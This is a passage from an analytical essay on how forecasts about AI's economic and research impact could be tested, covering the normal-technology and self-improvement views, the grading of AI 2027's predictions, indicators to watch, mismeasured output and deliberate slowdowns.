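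The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. For each indicator, the researchers estimate a trend up to 2019, hold it flat at its 2010 level, and simulate the range of values that chance would then produce. They count a value in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence and one in the next 15% as mild. An indicator that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can therefore earn a strong rating, and both of the indicators rated strong are continuing old upward trends. The lab deliberately counts a lasting trend as evidence, but if these trends would probably have continued anyway, they do little to tell the views apart.

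Interest rates may be more informative. The lab rated them neutral in an earlier edition and mild in July. But a rise would be ambiguous, because heavy government borrowing can also push rates up.

### Forecasting and persuasion

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction depends on economic statistics. They think sheer calculation gives computers a decisive advantage in chess, but in forecasting they expect a trained team with simple tools to get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow.

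A test of the second prediction might compare AI with champion debaters at changing people's opinions, or with professional fundraisers at collecting donations. These opponents would clearly count as trained, and if AI were several times as effective, the difference would be meaningful by any ordinary standard.

It would be less clear whether people had acted against their own interests. People can change their opinion in a debate without losing anything. A donation costs the donor money, but people often give to causes they care about and are glad they did. Such a result would therefore count against the general idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it would not fully meet the prediction's terms. An experiment closer to those terms might measure whether AI can get people to accept an offer that they have correctly identified as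 bad for them, with losses small enough for the experiment to be ethical.

Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction if AI systems and people answer the same geopolitical questions. To refute it, an AI would have to beat a trained team with tools, not just the average entrant or one excellent forecaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to improve human forecasting. If the team could copy the AI's answers, it would never do much worse than the AI, and the prediction would be hard to refute. A fair contest would have to specify in advance which tools the team can use and how large a lead counts as meaningful.

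Even if both predictions proved clearly wrong, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, which depends on slow adoption. They say that a new breakthrough should not make people more sceptical of their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not have made people more sympathetic to it. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. They consider its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and its predictions about social effects mostly wrong, which they say Kokotajlo conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is a good reason to score predictions about capability and society separately.

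### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most long-run forecasts because it gives figures for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated the pace of real events relative to its own scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
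| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |

The overall score was about 65%, but calculating it required several choices. The project averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. Progress in coding time horizons was 4% faster than a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but about a third slower than the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error.

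The score for how much AI speeds up software research was especially low. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the project explained that this was mostly because the forecasters had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping in early 2025, not because they had observed much slower improvement. A low score can therefore result from a wrong estimate of the starting point.

In the scenario, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those dates become late 2027 and mid-2029. The project moved them later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

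AI progress fell behind the scenario in *AI 2027*, but this did not refute the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In a note added to the scenario, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published it, but that their median dates were later. An event can be more likely in 2027 than in any other year and still have a better than even chance of happening after 2027.

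The assessment then changed sharply when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts it five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

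This is a large revision to make after one set of measurements at one company. METR says it would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have sped up the work by about 1.2 to 2.6 times. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected research to speed up somewhat before strong AGI, so the measurement supports earlier dates for people who already hold the self-improvement view more than it supports the view itself.

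The new forecast will be a much better test. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving by the end of 2027 is 60% under the self-improvement view and 5% under its rivals. A reader who began with 50% confidence in the self-improvement view would rise to about 92% if it arrived and fall to about 30% if it didn't. Two years of growth statistics would be unlikely to change the reader's confidence as much.

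Other forecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were too slow as well. These results are a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' short-term predictions about AI capability, but they don't show who will be right about AI's economic effects.

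### What to watch

The table below shows what each view implies for five indicators. Few people have published forecasts for all five, so many entries are inferences from the arguments in earlier sections. The dates for the self-improvement view assume the AI Futures Project's timelines and no deliberate slowdown.

| Indicator | Normal-technology view | Acceleration view | Slowdown view | Self-improvement view |
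|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed with human effort held fixed | Gradual gains into the 2030s, limited by real-world feedback | Rises steeply once AI replaces researchers, at some point this century | Gains fade within years unless research inputs keep growing | Keeps accelerating from about 2027 |
| Capital's share of income | Changes slowly for decades as people move to new tasks | Rises towards 100% before or during explosive growth | No large rise this century unless AI replaces labour | Little change at first, then a steep rise in the 2030s |
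| Investment in AI | May boom in the 2020s, but pays off over decades | Keeps rising as a share of output as AI replaces labour | Must keep rising just to maintain progress, and eventually levels off | High through the 2020s, but software can keep improving if it stalls |
| Time from capability to wide use | Often decades, including for systems available by 2030 | Falls as growth accelerates | No specific prediction | Very short in laboratories already, and short elsewhere by the 2030s |
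| Output growth | Near its usual range into the 2030s | Passes 30% a year at some point this century | Falls over several decades | Near normal until strong AGI, then far higher, probably in the 2030s |

Output growth is the indicator people care about most, but it would be among the last to distinguish the views. Research speed should distinguish them sooner, but evaluators have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computers. They could give similar research projects and equal computing budgets to teams with and without the newest models, then repeat the comparison every year. The self-improvement view predicts that the advantage of teams with the newest models will keep growing, whereas a one-off gain would level off.

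The best test of the normal-technology view is how long AI takes to come into wide use, measured from when it can reliably do a job outside the laboratory rather than from when it passes an exam. In the joint statement in Asterisk, for example, the *AI 2027* group expected AI to become reliable at errands such as booking a flight plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. If AI can reliably do such errands by 2035, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of capability. How long people then take to hand the errands over would test their view of diffusion.

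Investment is harder to interpret because it measures what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. It calculates that the projected increase matches a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This is useful evidence that companies with money at stake expect large gains, but companies have built too much before, and a more productive AI sector need not make the whole economy grow explosively.

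### Vague terms and mismeasured output

Predictions need thresholds that people agree on before the result is known. Growth of 25% a year would be a singularity by Nordhaus's definition but would fall short of the 30% that defines explosive growth. That difference would hardly matter, since either figure would be extraordinary. Vagueness matters much more when the predicted change is smaller. The joint statement's prediction about research speed, for example, had no threshold.

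Statistics can also miss real output. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official figures fail to capture the benefits of apps and other digital products, and Nordhaus accepts that they understate some gains, for instance in mobile phones. But if information technology were making other industries much more productive, those industries' measured productivity should rise even if nobody measured the technology itself correctly. Nordhaus found no broad rise of that kind up to 2014.

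Even correct statistics can mislead people about the cause. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the rising part of the J-curve. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent growth to 2009, when productivity rose because hours of work fell faster than output. In the boom of the late 1990s, however, output growth rose to about 5% a year. The tracker from Brynjolfsson's own laboratory showed no break in labour productivity in July 2026, so one strong year was not enough to establish a new trend.

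These problems make small, early changes the hardest to detect. An error of one percentage point in measured growth could hide the first effects of AI, but an economy that doubled every two or three years would be noticeable despite any plausible error.

### Deliberate slowdowns

The tests also depend on companies and governments letting AI develop and spread as fast as it can. In 2026 some laboratories held it back. OpenAI, for example, restricted work on its most capable model in August. If such restrictions became widespread and lasted for years, growth might stay ordinary even if AI could improve itself rapidly. That would not refute the self-improvement view, which is about what happens when AI does the research.

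Suppose a reader gives that view a 40% chance and looks for a self-sustaining acceleration in research by 2032. The probabilities below are illustrations.

| | Chance of no acceleration if the view is right | Chance of no acceleration if it is wrong | Reader's estimate after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds AI back | 20% | 90% | 13% |
| Laboratories or governments hold AI back for years | 90% | 95% | 39% |

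The same observation is strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. To learn from it, people therefore have to record how much computing power laboratories were allowed to use, which experiments they cancelled and which finished systems they withheld.

Someone whose forecast fails could also use a slowdown as an excuse, blaming any safety rule, however minor. To prevent this, forecasters should say in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown and how much delay it could explain. A two-month pause at one company might move a forecast by a few months, but not by ten years. The excuse would be even weaker if other laboratories kept working at full speed and saw no acceleration either.

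Slowdowns make the normal-technology view harder to test too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to limit AI's use, and they recommend some of those limits. If governments restrict a technology that could otherwise have transformed the economy within a few years, and growth stays ordinary as a result, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the power of institutions, but *AI 2027* could still be right about what the technology can do. Comparing countries or industries with different rules would help separate the two claims. Slow adoption of capable AI even where people were free to use it would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow for reasons other than legal restrictions.
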